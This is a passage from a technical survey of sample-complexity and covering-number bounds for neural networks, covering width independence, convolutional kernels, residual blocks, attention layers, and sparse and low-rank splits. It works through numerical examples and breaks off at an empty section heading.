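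*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (Magen and Shamir, 2023) studies functions $x\mapsto f(Ax)$ with $\|x\|\le1$, where $f$ is a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $K$. The only constraint on $A$ is its Frobenius distance from a reference matrix $M$, $\|A-M\|_F\le D$. If $A$ is a single row, about $K^2D^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples are enough for accuracy $\varepsilon$, whatever the reference matrix and the input dimension.

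For matrices with $M=0$, the required number of examples is still independent of width but exponential in $K^2D^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithms in the exponent. The proof of the upper bound uses the fact that at most $r=K^2D^2/\varepsilon^2$ singular values can exceed $\varepsilon/K$. Dropping the others changes $f(Ax)$ by at most $\varepsilon$ and leaves a Lipschitz function of $r$ numbers. The class of all such functions has a finite cover, but its entropy grows exponentially with $r$. With $K=D=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, $r$ is 100 and the covering bound exceeds $10^{190}$. A lower bound matches the upper bound up to logarithms in the exponent, so the exponential growth is unavoidable.

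The same argument covers deep networks if we treat everything above the first layer as the Lipschitz function. The resulting bound is finite and requires a limit on the Frobenius norm of only the first layer, along with limits on the spectral norms of all later layers. Neither width nor depth appears in the bound, but its numerical values are useless in practice.

With a nonzero reference, no width-free bound is possible for general $f$. Magen and Shamir prove that even when the reference has small spectral norm, the class can shatter any number $m$ of inputs, meaning that it can produce every pattern of outputs at least $\varepsilon$ above or below a threshold. The following construction is similar to theirs.

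1. Let input $x_i$ have the value $1/\sqrt2$ in coordinate $i$ and in an extra coordinate $m+1$, and zeros elsewhere.
2. Let $M$ multiply the first $m$ coordinates by $2\varepsilon$ and ignore the last, so that $Mx_i$ identifies the input.
3. Add $2^m$ further neurons, one for each pattern of signs. To select a pattern, give its neuron a weight of 1 on the extra coordinate.
4. Let $f$ read the input's index and the selected pattern, and output $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ accordingly.

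For $\varepsilon\le1/4$, any two signals that need different outputs are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, so $f$ can have Lipschitz constant 1. $A$ and $M$ differ in one entry, so their Frobenius distance is 1. $M$ has spectral norm $2\varepsilon$ but Frobenius norm $2\varepsilon\sqrt m$, so the construction is impossible within a fixed distance of zero.

The (2,1) distance is also 1, so the norm-based cover applies. Its entropy bound grows with $\ln W$, which is about $m\ln2$. The class can produce all $2^m$ patterns, so its entropy at a fixed small radius must also grow in proportion to $m$. The logarithm of the width is therefore necessary for general Lipschitz activations and nonzero references.

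A class can be learnable even if no width-free cover exists. Magen and Shamir note that when $f$ is a convex loss, stochastic gradient descent with one small step per example has an expected excess risk of at most $KD/\sqrt n$ at any width. With $K=D=1$, 100 examples guarantee an expected excess risk of at most 0.1. They also prove that the class can shatter arbitrarily many inputs even when $f$ is convex. The training and true risks may then be far apart for some matrices in the class, so bounding the largest gap between them cannot explain why stochastic gradient descent succeeds.

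Requiring the activation to act on each neuron separately rules out functions like the $f$ in the construction. For one hidden layer and a smooth activation, Magen and Shamir prove a width-free bound for nonzero references that depends only polynomially on the norms and $1/\varepsilon$. They leave open whether smoothness is necessary. For deeper networks with zero references, they need only a Lipschitz activation, but their complexity bound contains a factor of $(\ln n)^{3(L-1)/2}$. For five layers and 60,000 examples, this factor alone is about 1.8 million.

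### Classes with any number of neurons

Limits on the absolute weights into each neuron lead to classes that contain networks of every width. In July 2026, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, defined such classes recursively. The first class $\mathcal B_1$ contains affine functions with bounded weights. For ReLU networks, $\mathcal B_L$ contains all sums

$$\sum_kv_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(f_k),\qquad f_k\in\mathcal B_{L-1},\quad\sum_k|v_k|\le1,$$

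with any number of terms, together with their limits. The norm of a function is the factor by which we must enlarge $\mathcal B_L$ to include it. The path norm of any network that computes the function is an upper bound on this norm, up to the scaling of the first layer.

Up to constants, the entropy of $\mathcal B_L$ in the mean-square distance is at most

$$\frac{L+\ln d}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $d$ is the input dimension. The bound for the uniform distance has an extra factor of $d^2$ and logarithms. In Anthony and Bartlett's 1999 bound for similar constraints, the exponent of $1/\varepsilon$ was $2L$. Nakhleh and Nowak reverse the order of Dudley's argument: they first bound the Rademacher complexity by peeling and then deduce the entropy from it. This is possible because a class with many well-separated functions must correlate with random signs.

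For ReLU networks and common input distributions, the entropy is at least of order $\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+3)}$. With $d = 784$ inputs the exponent is 1.992, so the upper bound can improve only slightly in high dimensions. The lower bound comes from the two-layer class. Nakhleh and Nowak explain that the gap between the bounds is hard to close because little is known about which functions the deeper classes add. They prove that, with a single input, depth enlarges the class by at most a constant factor.

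They also show that common activations such as GELU, a smooth variant of the ReLU, give equivalent norms at each fixed depth. The constants in this equivalence can grow exponentially with depth, though for GELU the base is only about 1.5.

The number of neurons does not appear in these entropy bounds, but it can still affect them through the norm. In a random matrix of width 1,000, the absolute weights into each neuron sum to about 25, so each such layer multiplies the path norm by about 25. Entropy grows with the square of the factor by which the class is enlarged. The bounds are therefore independent of width only for networks whose path norms stay bounded as width increases.

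### Compressing one fixed network

If every wide network in a class were close to some narrow one, we could cover the narrow networks instead. *Width-Independent Compressibility of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ziyin, August 2026) proves a result of this kind for one network at a time. The activation must be analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point, and the inputs must lie in a sufficiently small region. For fixed depth and input dimension $d$, some network of the same depth with hidden widths of order $(\ln(1/\varepsilon))^d$ agrees with the original to within $\varepsilon$ on the whole region.

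Their proof works by matching derivatives. A hidden layer contributes a sum $\sum_iv_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,g(x)\rangle)$ to the next layer, where $g$ stands for the layers below. Matching all derivatives of this sum at $x=0$ up to order $k$ imposes $\binom{d+k}{d}$ linear conditions on each output coordinate. By linear algebra, at most that many of the original neurons can meet these conditions once we adjust their outgoing weights. The error comes from the rest of the Taylor series and shrinks geometrically in $k$. Compressing the layers from last to first keeps the constants from growing too large.

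The number of neurons grows rapidly with the input dimension. With $k=5$, it is 21 in dimension 2, 3,003 in dimension 10 and about 2.5 trillion in dimension 784. The number can be smaller if the inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface, but the theorem requires them to lie on it exactly.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of width 512 on a function of two variables. They then compressed each network to the smallest width that kept its error within 5 percent of the original's. The median width over five runs was 28, which reduces the number of parameters by a factor of 304. The method worked even though the inputs covered a larger region than the theorem allows.

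The theorem does not provide a cover of a network class, because its constants depend on the weights of the original network. Wang and colleagues state that it gives no common width for a family of ever wider networks. If the other constants stay bounded, the compressed width depends on the sums of absolute outgoing weights only through a logarithm. If all these quantities were bounded uniformly across the class, rounding the narrow networks' weights to a grid would give a cover whose entropy grows only as a power of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

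For ReLU networks, which the theorem excludes, bounding the path norm cannot give such a cover, because Nakhleh and Nowak's lower bound on the entropy grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, faster than any power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

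## Convolutional, residual and attention layers

The covers so far let every entry of a weight matrix vary independently. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, and an attention layer applies the same matrices to every token of a sequence. A cover that ignores this sharing gives a bound that grows with the size of the image or the length of the sequence. Residual networks add a layer's input to its output, which instead changes the step of the proof that tracks how errors propagate.

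### One kernel, many copies

Let an image have $d\times d$ pixels with $c$ numbers, called channels, at each pixel. A convolutional layer with $c$ output channels has a kernel of $k\times k\times c\times c$ weights. It computes each output from the $k\times k$ patch around a pixel, using the same weights for every patch. The operation is linear, so we can write it as a matrix with $cd^2$ rows and columns. Each weight appears $d^2$ times in this matrix if we ignore the edges. For a $32\times32$ image with 64 channels and a $3\times3$ kernel, the kernel has 36,864 weights, and the matrix has 37.7 million nonzero entries.

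We could apply the matrix covering lemma of Bartlett and colleagues to the large matrix, but its (2,1) norm counts each filter $d^2$ times, and the cover provides for copies that change separately. Graf and colleagues cover the kernel $K$ instead. They measure it by

$$\|K\|_{2,1}=\sum_{o,a,b}\Big(\sum_jK_{ojab}^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $o$ is the output channel, $j$ the input channel and $(a,b)$ the position within the kernel. If this norm is at most $b_K$ and the kernel has $p$ weights, the layer's outputs on the data $X$ have entropy at most

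$$\Big\lceil\frac{\|X\|_F^2\,b_K^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big\rceil\ln(2p),$$

and counting the same samples without their order gives a parameter-based alternative.

The proof again uses Maurey's lemma, with different vertices. A kernel with a single nonzero entry copies one input channel, shifted by a few pixels, into one output channel. Shifting does not increase the channel's Euclidean norm, so the coefficient for the entry $K_{ojab}$ is at most $|K_{ojab}|$ times the norm of channel $j$ over the whole data set. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the coefficients sum to at most $\|X\|_F\|K\|_{2,1}$. Taking the Euclidean norm over kernel positions as well would increase the data norm by a factor of $k$, because all $k^2$ shifts copy the same channel.

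The (2,1) norm of the large matrix exceeds the kernel norm by a factor of at least $d^2/k$, which is 341 in the example. The number of draws depends on the square of the norm, so covering the kernel reduces the number of draws by a factor of more than 116,000. The 2019 bounds for multi-class convolutional networks avoid the copies by instead measuring the data by its longest patch. As Graf and colleagues point out, these bounds then depend on the spatial size again through the Lipschitz constants when we join the layers.

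### A bound without the image size

Long and Sedghi's bound also doesn't depend on the image size, but it does depend on the number of parameters. Their basic theorem assumes $L$ convolutional layers with $c$ channels each, inputs of length at most 1, and activations such as ReLU or tanh. At initialization, each convolution has spectral norm 1. The last layer is a fixed vector of length 1, and the loss lies between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant $\lambda\ge1$. Let $\beta\ge5$ be an upper bound on the spectral distance from initialization, summed over layers, and let $p=Lk^2c^2$ be the number of kernel weights.

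By the near-initialization lemma, the loss changes by at most $\lambda e^\beta$ times the change in the weights. A cover of the kernels at radius $r=\varepsilon/(\lambda e^\beta)$ is therefore enough. In $p$ dimensions and in any norm, at most $(3\beta/r)^p$ balls of radius $r$ cover a ball of radius $\beta\ge r$. The balls of radius $r/2$ around the members of a largest $r$-packing are disjoint and fit inside a ball of radius $\beta+r/2$, so comparing volumes limits their number. The entropy is then at most

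$$p\ln\frac{3\beta\lambda e^\beta}{\varepsilon},$$

in which the exponential contributes only $\beta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and for large enough $n$, every network in the class has a generalization gap of at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{p(\beta+\ln\lambda)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The image size does not appear in the bound because $p$ counts each shared weight once and the spectral norm measures the effect of all its copies together. Long and Sedghi also allow pooling and fully connected layers. If the initial norms are at most $1+\nu$ and the inputs have length at most $\chi$, then $\beta+\nu L+\ln(\chi\lambda\beta)$ replaces $\beta+\ln\lambda$ in the bound.

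They compare their bound with the 2017 bound on an example. Every layer starts as the identity, and training adds $1/k^2$ to each kernel entry. The added kernel averages each patch, sums the averages over the channels, and writes the result to every output channel. It multiplies a constant image with equal channels by $c$, so each layer ends with spectral norm $c+1$, and $\beta=cL$. In the large matrix, training changes the weight vector of each of the $cd^2$ neurons by a vector of length $\sqrt c/k$, so the (2,1) distance is $c^{3/2}d^2/k$. The table gives the leading term of each bound for $\lambda=1$, without constants and logarithms. The row for the kernel cover applies the norm of Graf and colleagues to the same example, where the kernel distance is $c^{3/2}$.

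| Bound | Factor multiplying $1/\sqrt n$ | $L=10$, $c=64$, $k=3$, $d=32$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues, full matrix | $(c+1)^L\,L^{3/2}\sqrt c\;d^2/k$ | $1.2\times10^{23}$ |
| Graf and colleagues, kernel norm | $(c+1)^L\,L^{3/2}\sqrt c$ | $3.4\times10^{20}$ |
| Long and Sedghi | $c^{3/2}kL$ | 15,360 |

Covering the kernel removes the dependence on image size, and moving the norms inside a logarithm reduces the growth from $(c+1)^L$ to $L$. The same improvement also occurs for fully connected layers. When these layers have width $W$, start as the identity and gain a Hadamard matrix divided by $\sqrt W$, Long and Sedghi obtain $WL$, whereas the 2017 bound gives $2^LL^{3/2}W$.

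Their bound is still far from useful in the convolutional example, since even with $C=1$ it falls below 1 only with about 236 million images. Part of the excess comes from bounding the product of the norms by $e^\beta$. Here $\beta$ is 640, while the logarithm of the actual product $65^{10}$ is about 42. Long and Sedghi note that a bound in terms of the Lipschitz constants would be tighter but more complicated.

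### Sums and skip connections

A residual block computes $f(x)=g(x)+h(x)$, where the shortcut $g$ is fixed, and usually the identity, and the branch $h$ is a short network. Graf and colleagues give two rules from which we can build a cover of any network made of sums and compositions. For sums,

$$N(\mathcal F_1+\mathcal F_2,\ \varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)\le N(\mathcal F_1,\varepsilon_1)\,N(\mathcal F_2,\varepsilon_2),$$

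because we can add a nearby member of one cover to a nearby member of the other. For compositions in which every outer function has Lipschitz constant at most $\kappa$,

$$N(\mathcal G\circ\mathcal F,\ \varepsilon_{\mathcal G}+\kappa\varepsilon_{\mathcal F})\le N(\mathcal F,\varepsilon_{\mathcal F})\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}N(\mathcal G,\varepsilon_{\mathcal G}),$$

where the distance between outer functions is over the signals $f(X)$. This is one step of the tree of covers.

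A fixed shortcut is its own cover with error zero, so a block has no more entropy than its branch. What the shortcut changes is how errors from earlier blocks propagate. Let $P$ be the product of the Lipschitz constants in the branch. If two inputs $u$ and $\hat u$ enter a block with an identity shortcut, then

$$\|f(u)-f(\hat u)\|\le\|u-\hat u\|+\|h(u)-h(\hat u)\|\le(1+P)\,\|u-\hat u\| .$$

For a general shortcut its Lipschitz constant replaces the 1. An error that arises inside the branch does not pass through that block's shortcut, so only the branch layers above it amplify it before it reaches the next block. In the network bound, the ratio $b/s$ of a layer in block $i$ is therefore multiplied by

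$$P_i\prod_{l\ne i}(1+P_l)$$

instead of the product over all layers, if the activations between blocks have Lipschitz constant 1.

With ten blocks and $P=1$ in each, an error can grow by a factor of 1,024, whereas ten plain layers with Lipschitz constant 1 would not enlarge it. With $P=1/L$, the growth factor stays below $e$ at any depth. The triangle inequality also ignores cancellation between shortcut and branch. If every branch computes $-x/2$, each block halves its input, so ten blocks shrink an error about a thousandfold, but the bound still allows growth by a factor of 58.

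The theorem of Graf and colleagues requires that every branch layer have a bounded Lipschitz constant and a bounded (2,1) distance, and that all shortcuts and activations map zero to zero. It holds for any depth and sample size. The theorem does not cover batch normalization if we treat it as a fixed operation that gives each batch mean zero and variance one, because that operation magnifies small differences without limit when the variance is small and so is not Lipschitz.

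### A perturbation passes through attention

The input of an attention layer is a sequence of $T$ tokens $x_1,\ldots,x_T$, each a vector of $D$ numbers. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, define a layer that computes, for each token $x_\tau$,

$$z_t=x_\tau^\top A_{QK}\,x_t,\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s}e^{z_s}},\qquad y_\tau=A_C\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{t=1}^Ta_t\,A_Vx_t\Big).$$

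The query–key matrix $A_{QK}$ (in practice a product of two matrices) gives each token a score $z_t$, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights $a_t$ that sum to 1. The layer then averages the values $A_Vx_t$ with these weights. Transformers usually run several such heads in parallel and add their outputs, so the sum rule applies.

Suppose tokens have length at most $R$, $A_V$ has spectral norm at most $v$, and we perturb $A_{QK}$ by $\Delta_{QK}$ and $A_V$ by $\Delta_V$.

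1. Each score changes by at most $\eta=R^2\|\Delta_{QK}\|_\sigma$.
2. The derivative of $a_i$ with respect to $z_j$ is $a_i(1-a_i)$ for $i=j$ and $-a_ia_j$ otherwise. The absolute values of all these derivatives add up to $2\sum_ia_i(1-a_i)\le2$. The absolute changes in the weights therefore add up to at most $2\eta$.
3. The values have length at most $vR$, so the new weights move the average by at most $2\eta vR$. The change in $A_V$ moves each value by at most $R\|\Delta_V\|_\sigma$, and an average of errors is no longer than the longest of them.

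Before the activation, the output thus moves by at most

$$2vR^3\|\Delta_{QK}\|_\sigma+R\|\Delta_V\|_\sigma .$$

The activation and $A_C$ multiply this by their Lipschitz constants. The bound does not depend on the number of tokens because the weights sum to 1. If $v=R=1$ and no score or value moves by more than 0.01, the average moves by at most 0.03. The constant 2 in the second step can be replaced by 1 because the weights change at a total rate equal to the mean absolute deviation of the score changes, which is at most $\eta$.

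In a deep transformer, the tokens carry errors from earlier layers. If each token is off by at most $\delta$ and $A_{QK}$ has spectral norm at most $q$, each score is off by at most $2Rq\delta$, because there is a token on each side of the product. The average is then off by at most $v(1+4qR^2)\delta$. This factor grows with $R^2$, so the tokens must have small norm for the bound to be useful. Edelman and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, project every token onto the unit ball between layers, which never increases distances. With $R=q=v=1$ and Lipschitz constant 1 for the rest of the layer, each layer multiplies errors by up to 5, and ten layers multiply them by up to about 9.8 million. The sharper softmax constant reduces the ten-layer factor to $3^{10}$, about 59,000.

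*Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (2026) also bounds the softmax independently of the size of the scores. It applies this bound recursively, block by block, and uses the resulting sensitivity to build a parameter-counting cover.

### The number of tokens

The perturbation bound depends on the largest error on any token, so the cover must be accurate on every token of every training example. Edelman and colleagues treat the $n$ sequences as one sample of $nT$ vectors and cover the maps $x\mapsto A_{QK}x$ and $x\mapsto A_Vx$ in the largest-error distance. For a linear map whose (2,1) norm is at most $b$, the entropy is of order

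$$\frac{R^2b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln(DnT),$$

up to other logarithms. The correction argument for single predictors explains the logarithm: each correction only has to name one of the $nT$ vectors. A cover based on the sum of squared errors over all tokens would instead have a data norm of up to $R\sqrt{nT}$, and its entropy would grow linearly in $T$. With 10,000 examples and $D=512$, lengthening the sequences from a thousand to a million tokens raises the logarithm from 22 to 29.

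Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, remove $T$ by covering the map on all possible tokens at once. Suppose the absolute values of all the weights in $A$ add up to at most $b_1$. Maurey's lemma then applies to the matrix itself, with single-entry matrices as vertices, and gives an $\hat A$ with $\|A-\hat A\|_F\le\varepsilon/R$. For every token of length at most $R$,

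$$\|Ax-\hat Ax\|\le\|A-\hat A\|_F\,\|x\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The number of vectors in the sample no longer matters. In another version, Trauger and Tewari limit the sum of the absolute values of each token's coordinates, $\|x\|_1$. Such a token is a weighted average of $D$ scaled coordinate vectors and their negatives, so a cover that is accurate on the $D$ coordinate vectors is accurate on every token.

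| Cover of $x\mapsto Ax$ for a $D\times D$ matrix | Limit on tokens | Limit on weights | Entropy times $\varepsilon^2$, up to constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | $\Vert x\Vert\le R$ | (2,1) norm at most $b$ | $R^2b^2\ln(DnT)$ |
| Trauger and Tewari, all weights | $\Vert x\Vert\le R$ | Absolute weights sum to at most $b_1$ | $R^2b_1^2\ln(2D^2+1)$ |
| Trauger and Tewari, coordinate vectors | $\Vert x\Vert_1\le R_1$ | (2,1) norm at most $b$ | $R_1^2b^2\ln(D^2)$ |

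A third version limits the absolute weights that leave each input coordinate, but it puts a factor of $D$ outside the logarithm.

Removing $\ln T$ can make the bound larger overall. For a $512\times512$ matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance $1/512$, the absolute values of the weights sum to about 9,200, while the (2,1) norm is about 512. With 10,000 sequences of a thousand tokens, the entropy bound without $T$ is about 190 times the bound with $\ln T$, ignoring constants. The bound without $T$ is better when each neuron has only a few large weights. Limiting $\|x\|_1$ has a similar drawback, since it can be $\sqrt D$ times the Euclidean length. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) limits the singular values of the attention matrices instead.

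A bound without an explicit $T$ can still depend on the sequence length through the norms. For a head to put half its weight on one token while the other $T-1$ tokens have equal scores, that token's score must exceed theirs by $\ln(T-1)$. With tokens of length at most 1, all scores lie between $-q$ and $q$, so $q$ must be at least $\frac12\ln(T-1)$, which is 3.5 for a thousand tokens and 6.9 for a million. Since the entropy depends on the square of the norm, the bound grows as $(\ln T)^2$ for heads that have to single out one token.

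For a single layer that reads its prediction from one special token, Trauger and Tewari bound the Rademacher complexity at order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. The bound includes the norms of the value, output and readout weights as factors. They extend it to deeper transformers by using their covers in the multi-layer analysis of Edelman and colleagues.

Parameter-counting covers avoid $T$ more easily, since all tokens share the same matrices. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) gives an entropy that is linear in the vocabulary size $V$ and independent of document length, whereas an arbitrary predictor would need a separate distribution for each of the $V^T$ possible texts. Sharing helps only if the number of matrices does not grow with the sequence. *Learning Theory of Transformers* (Shi and Liao, 2026) approximates functions with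 two attention blocks, and the sequence length appears explicitly in its entropy bound only inside the logarithm. But the first block has $T+2$ heads, so the number of parameters and the entropy both grow linearly with $T$.

### Faster rates and longer sequences

Two papers from 2026 claim errors of order $1/n$ for multi-layer transformers, under very different assumptions. In March, Li and colleagues combined offset Rademacher complexity with the covers above. They assume real-valued weights, independent examples, and tokens that each layer projects onto the unit ball. Their bound depends on depth through the product of the factors $1+4q$ and the other norms. Like Trauger and Tewari, they limit the sum of absolute weights in each matrix in their norm-based theorem, but the extra logarithm noted earlier undermines that theorem's $1/n$ rate.

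Their rank-based theorem also leads to a rate of roughly $1/n$, without assuming a Bernstein condition. The earlier example with the absolute error shows that this rate cannot hold for every Lipschitz loss. Because the entropy is logarithmic in $1/\varepsilon$, the product over layers appears only inside a logarithm. The theorem takes the entropy of a rank-$r$ layer to be a constant times $r$ times that logarithm, but the supporting lemma fixes an $r$-dimensional subspace in advance, while a trained matrix can use any such subspace. A $D\times D$ matrix of rank $r$ has $r(2D-r)$ free parameters (8,128 for $D=512$ and $r=8$), so the constant must grow with $D$.

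*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) bounds the error of transformers without using norms or covers. It assumes that the transformers compute with a finite set of numbers, so the class has a finite number $N$ of members, and that some member labels all the data correctly. A transformer with error probability above $\mu$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\mu)^n\le e^{-\mu n}$. By the union bound, $n\ge(\ln N+\ln(1/\delta))/\mu$ examples are enough to rule out all such transformers with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 16 bits per weight, about 1,100 examples per parameter are enough for an error of 0.01.

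Unlike the covering bounds, their result extends to sequences longer than any in training. It applies to transformers without positional encodings, whose behaviour matches that of an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. Let $C$ limit the number of state changes in the automaton that compares the trained transformer with the true one. If the two agree on all strings of length up to $C$, they agree on every string. For random strings of length $K$ over an alphabet of $s$ letters, the error at every greater length is at most of order

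$$\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{n\,a},$$

where $a$ is the probability of at least $C$ successes in $K$ independent trials with success probability $1/s$.

With two letters and $C=20$, strings of length 20 give $a\approx10^{-6}$ and strings of length 40 give $a\approx0.56$, so doubling the length reduces the required number of strings by a factor of about 590,000. Strings longer than 40 help little more, because $a$ cannot exceed 1. The guarantee is far from practical for realistic models, because the two available upper bounds on $C$ grow exponentially, one with the dimension of each head and the other with depth and alphabet size.

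## Covers that use sparsity, low rank and measured activations

Graf and colleagues bound the entropy of a layer by the smaller of two numbers, one based on the parameter count and one on norms. Neither works well for a matrix with a few large weights and many small ones. We can split such a matrix into its large and small weights, cover the large ones by rounding them to a grid, and cover the small ones through their effect on the data.

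### Splitting a matrix by the size of its weights

Suppose a layer has $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs, and every input vector has length at most $H$. We measure the error of a cover by the largest error of any neuron on any training example. Choose a threshold $\tau$ and split the layer's weight matrix as $A=A_{\rm big}+A_{\rm small}$, where $A_{\rm big}$ keeps the weights of magnitude at least $\tau$ and $A_{\rm small}$ keeps the rest.

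If $A_{\rm big}$ has $k$ nonzero weights, a cover that records their positions and rounded values has entropy $k$ times a logarithmic factor. For $A_{\rm small}$, the norm-based cover has entropy $\|A_{\rm small}\|_F^2H^2/\varepsilon^2$ times a logarithmic factor. By the rule for covering sums, the two entropies add.

For example, suppose a $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix has 1,000 weights of size 0.1 and 999,000 of size 0.0001, with $H=1$ and a permitted error of 0.01. Ignoring logarithms, the entropy is 1,000,000 for a grid cover and about 100,000 for a norm-based cover. If we split the matrix into its large and small weights and give each part half of the permitted error, the large weights contribute 1,000 and the small ones 400, for a total entropy of 1,400.

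### The ℓp quasi-norm

A bound for a whole class needs one number that limits both parts. Nong and Ledent (November 2026) use the $\ell_p$ quasi-norm

$$\|A\|_p=\Big(\sum_{i,j}|A_{ij}|^p\Big)^{1/p},\qquad 0<p\le1.$$

At $p=1$ this is the sum of the absolute weights. As $p$ approaches 0, $\|A\|_p^p$ approaches the number of nonzero weights, written $\|A\|_0$. It is called a quasi-norm because the triangle inequality fails for $p<1$. For example, at $p=1/2$, two matrices that each have a single nonzero weight of 1, in different positions, both have quasi-norm 1, but their sum has quasi-norm 4.

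If $\|A\|_p\le a$, at most $a^p/\tau^p$ weights can reach the threshold, because each of them adds at least $\tau^p$ to the sum. The other weights number at most $md$ and are all below $\tau$, so $\|A_{\rm small}\|_F^2\le md\,\tau^2$. Up to constants and logarithms, the entropy is therefore at most

$$\frac{a^p}{\tau^p}+\frac{md\,H^2\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

A higher threshold leaves fewer weights to count but a larger remainder. The best threshold gives a bound of order

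$$\Big(\frac{a^2H^2md}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)^{p/(p+2)},$$

which approaches the number of nonzero weights as $p\to0$.

We can improve the estimate of the remainder. Every weight below $\tau$ satisfies $|A_{ij}|^2\le\tau^{2-p}|A_{ij}|^p$, so $\|A_{\rm small}\|_F^2\le\tau^{2-p}a^p$. With $\tau=\varepsilon/H$, both terms become $(aH/\varepsilon)^p$, and the size of the matrix appears only in the logarithm. This bound has a larger exponent on the norms, but apart from constants it is smaller than the original whenever it is below $md$. Above $md$, counting all the parameters gives a better bound. In the example with $p=1$, the new bound is about 20,000, compared with 74,000 for the original. Both are far above 1,400 because the quasi-norm does not reflect that the weights come in two sizes.

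### The bound for a whole network

For a hidden layer, the cover must control the Euclidean length of the whole error vector. Nong and Ledent therefore measure the small weights by their (2,1) norm, which is at most $\tau m\sqrt d$. They then combine the layers with a tree of covers and divide the error among them optimally. For activations with Lipschitz constant 1 and the same $p$ in every layer, their generalization gap is at most of order

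$$\sqrt{\frac Ln}\;\gamma^{-\frac p{p+2}}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^Lq_i^{\frac{2p}{3p+2}}\Big)^{\frac{3p+2}{2p+4}},\qquad q_i=H\,\omega_i\,\|A_i\|_p\prod_{j\ne i}\|A_j\|_\sigma,$$

plus a term of order $L/\sqrt n$, with logarithms omitted. For a layer with $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the width factor $\omega_i$ is $m\sqrt d$ if the layer is hidden and $\sqrt{md}$ if it is the last. The factor $\sqrt L$ comes from the logarithm of the product of norms, which can grow in proportion to depth.

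The product of spectral norms and the margin now have the exponent $p/(p+2)$ instead of 1. For ten layers of norm 2, the product is 1,024, which contributes a factor of about 10 at $p=1$ and 4 at $p=1/2$. The width factors have the same exponent. At width 1,000, $\omega_i$ is about 32,000, which multiplies the bound by 32 at $p=1$ and by 1.6 at $p=0.1$. Nong and Ledent trace a factor of $\sqrt m$ to the change of norms between layers, as in the PAC-Bayes bound, and the remaining $\sqrt{md}$ to the estimate of the small weights. The sharper estimate above avoids the factor of $\sqrt{md}$.

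As $p\to0$ the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac Ln\sum_{i=1}^L\|A_i\|_0}.$$

Schmidt-Hieber's cover for sparse networks leads to a similar expression, but the number of nonzero weights must be fixed in advance. Nong and Ledent's bound holds for whatever number training produces, and they also prove it directly with a union bound over the possible sparsity levels. The versions with $p>0$ apply to trained matrices whose small weights are not exactly zero.

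The order $p$ can differ between layers, and another union bound lets us choose it after training. The penalty for a union bound over levels of $\|A\|_p$ would grow as $1/p$, because the quasi-norm can be very large when $p$ is small. For example, a thousand weights of 1 have a quasi-norm of $10^{300}$ at $p=0.01$. Nong and Ledent instead use levels of $\|A\|_p^p/\|A\|_\sigma^p$. This ratio is at most the number of nonzero weights, because no weight exceeds the spectral norm $\|A\|_\sigma$ in absolute value.

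### Splitting by singular values

Ledent and Alves first used this technique, which they call parametric interpolation, for matrix completion (filling in missing entries of a matrix). *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (October 2025) extended it to neural networks, splitting each weight matrix by its singular values instead of its entries. The sum of the $p$-th powers of the singular values controls the split and approaches the rank as $p\to0$.

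The part with large singular values has low rank, and an $m\times d$ matrix of rank $r$ has $r(m+d-r)$ free parameters. The part with small singular values has a small Frobenius norm. In the limit $p\to0$, the number of examples needed is of order $WrL^2$ for $L$ layers of width $W$ and rank $r$. With ten layers of width 1,000 and rank 10, $WrL^2$ is a hundred times smaller than the $W^2L^2$ for full matrices.

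One reason to expect low rank is a theorem about linear networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. If hidden layers are wide enough, the smallest sum of squared Frobenius norms among all ways to write a matrix $A$ as a product of $L$ matrices is

$$L\sum_j\sigma_j(A)^{2/L},$$

where $\sigma_j(A)$ are the singular values. With one layer, singular values of 1 and 0.01 contribute 1 and 0.0001 to the penalty. With ten layers they contribute 10 and about 4, so the penalty comes closer to counting the nonzero singular values. Related results hold for networks with activations, under more specific conditions.

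Sparsity and low rank are different properties, as Nong and Ledent illustrate with a diagonal matrix and a dense matrix of rank one. The table gives the numbers for $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrices of both kinds and for their sum.

| Matrix | Nonzero weights | Rank | Free parameters at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, with no zeros on the diagonal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rank one, with no zero entries | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,999 |
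| Sum of the two | At least 999,000 | At least 999 | At least 999,999 |

The sparse bound is much better for the diagonal matrix, and the low-rank bound for the rank-one matrix. Neither bound helps with the sum of the two matrices, although it takes only about 3,000 numbers to describe. One possible remedy is to use the rule for covering sums: cover a sparse part and a low-rank part separately and add their entropies. Nong and Ledent leave this combination to future work.

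### Adding measured activations to the loss

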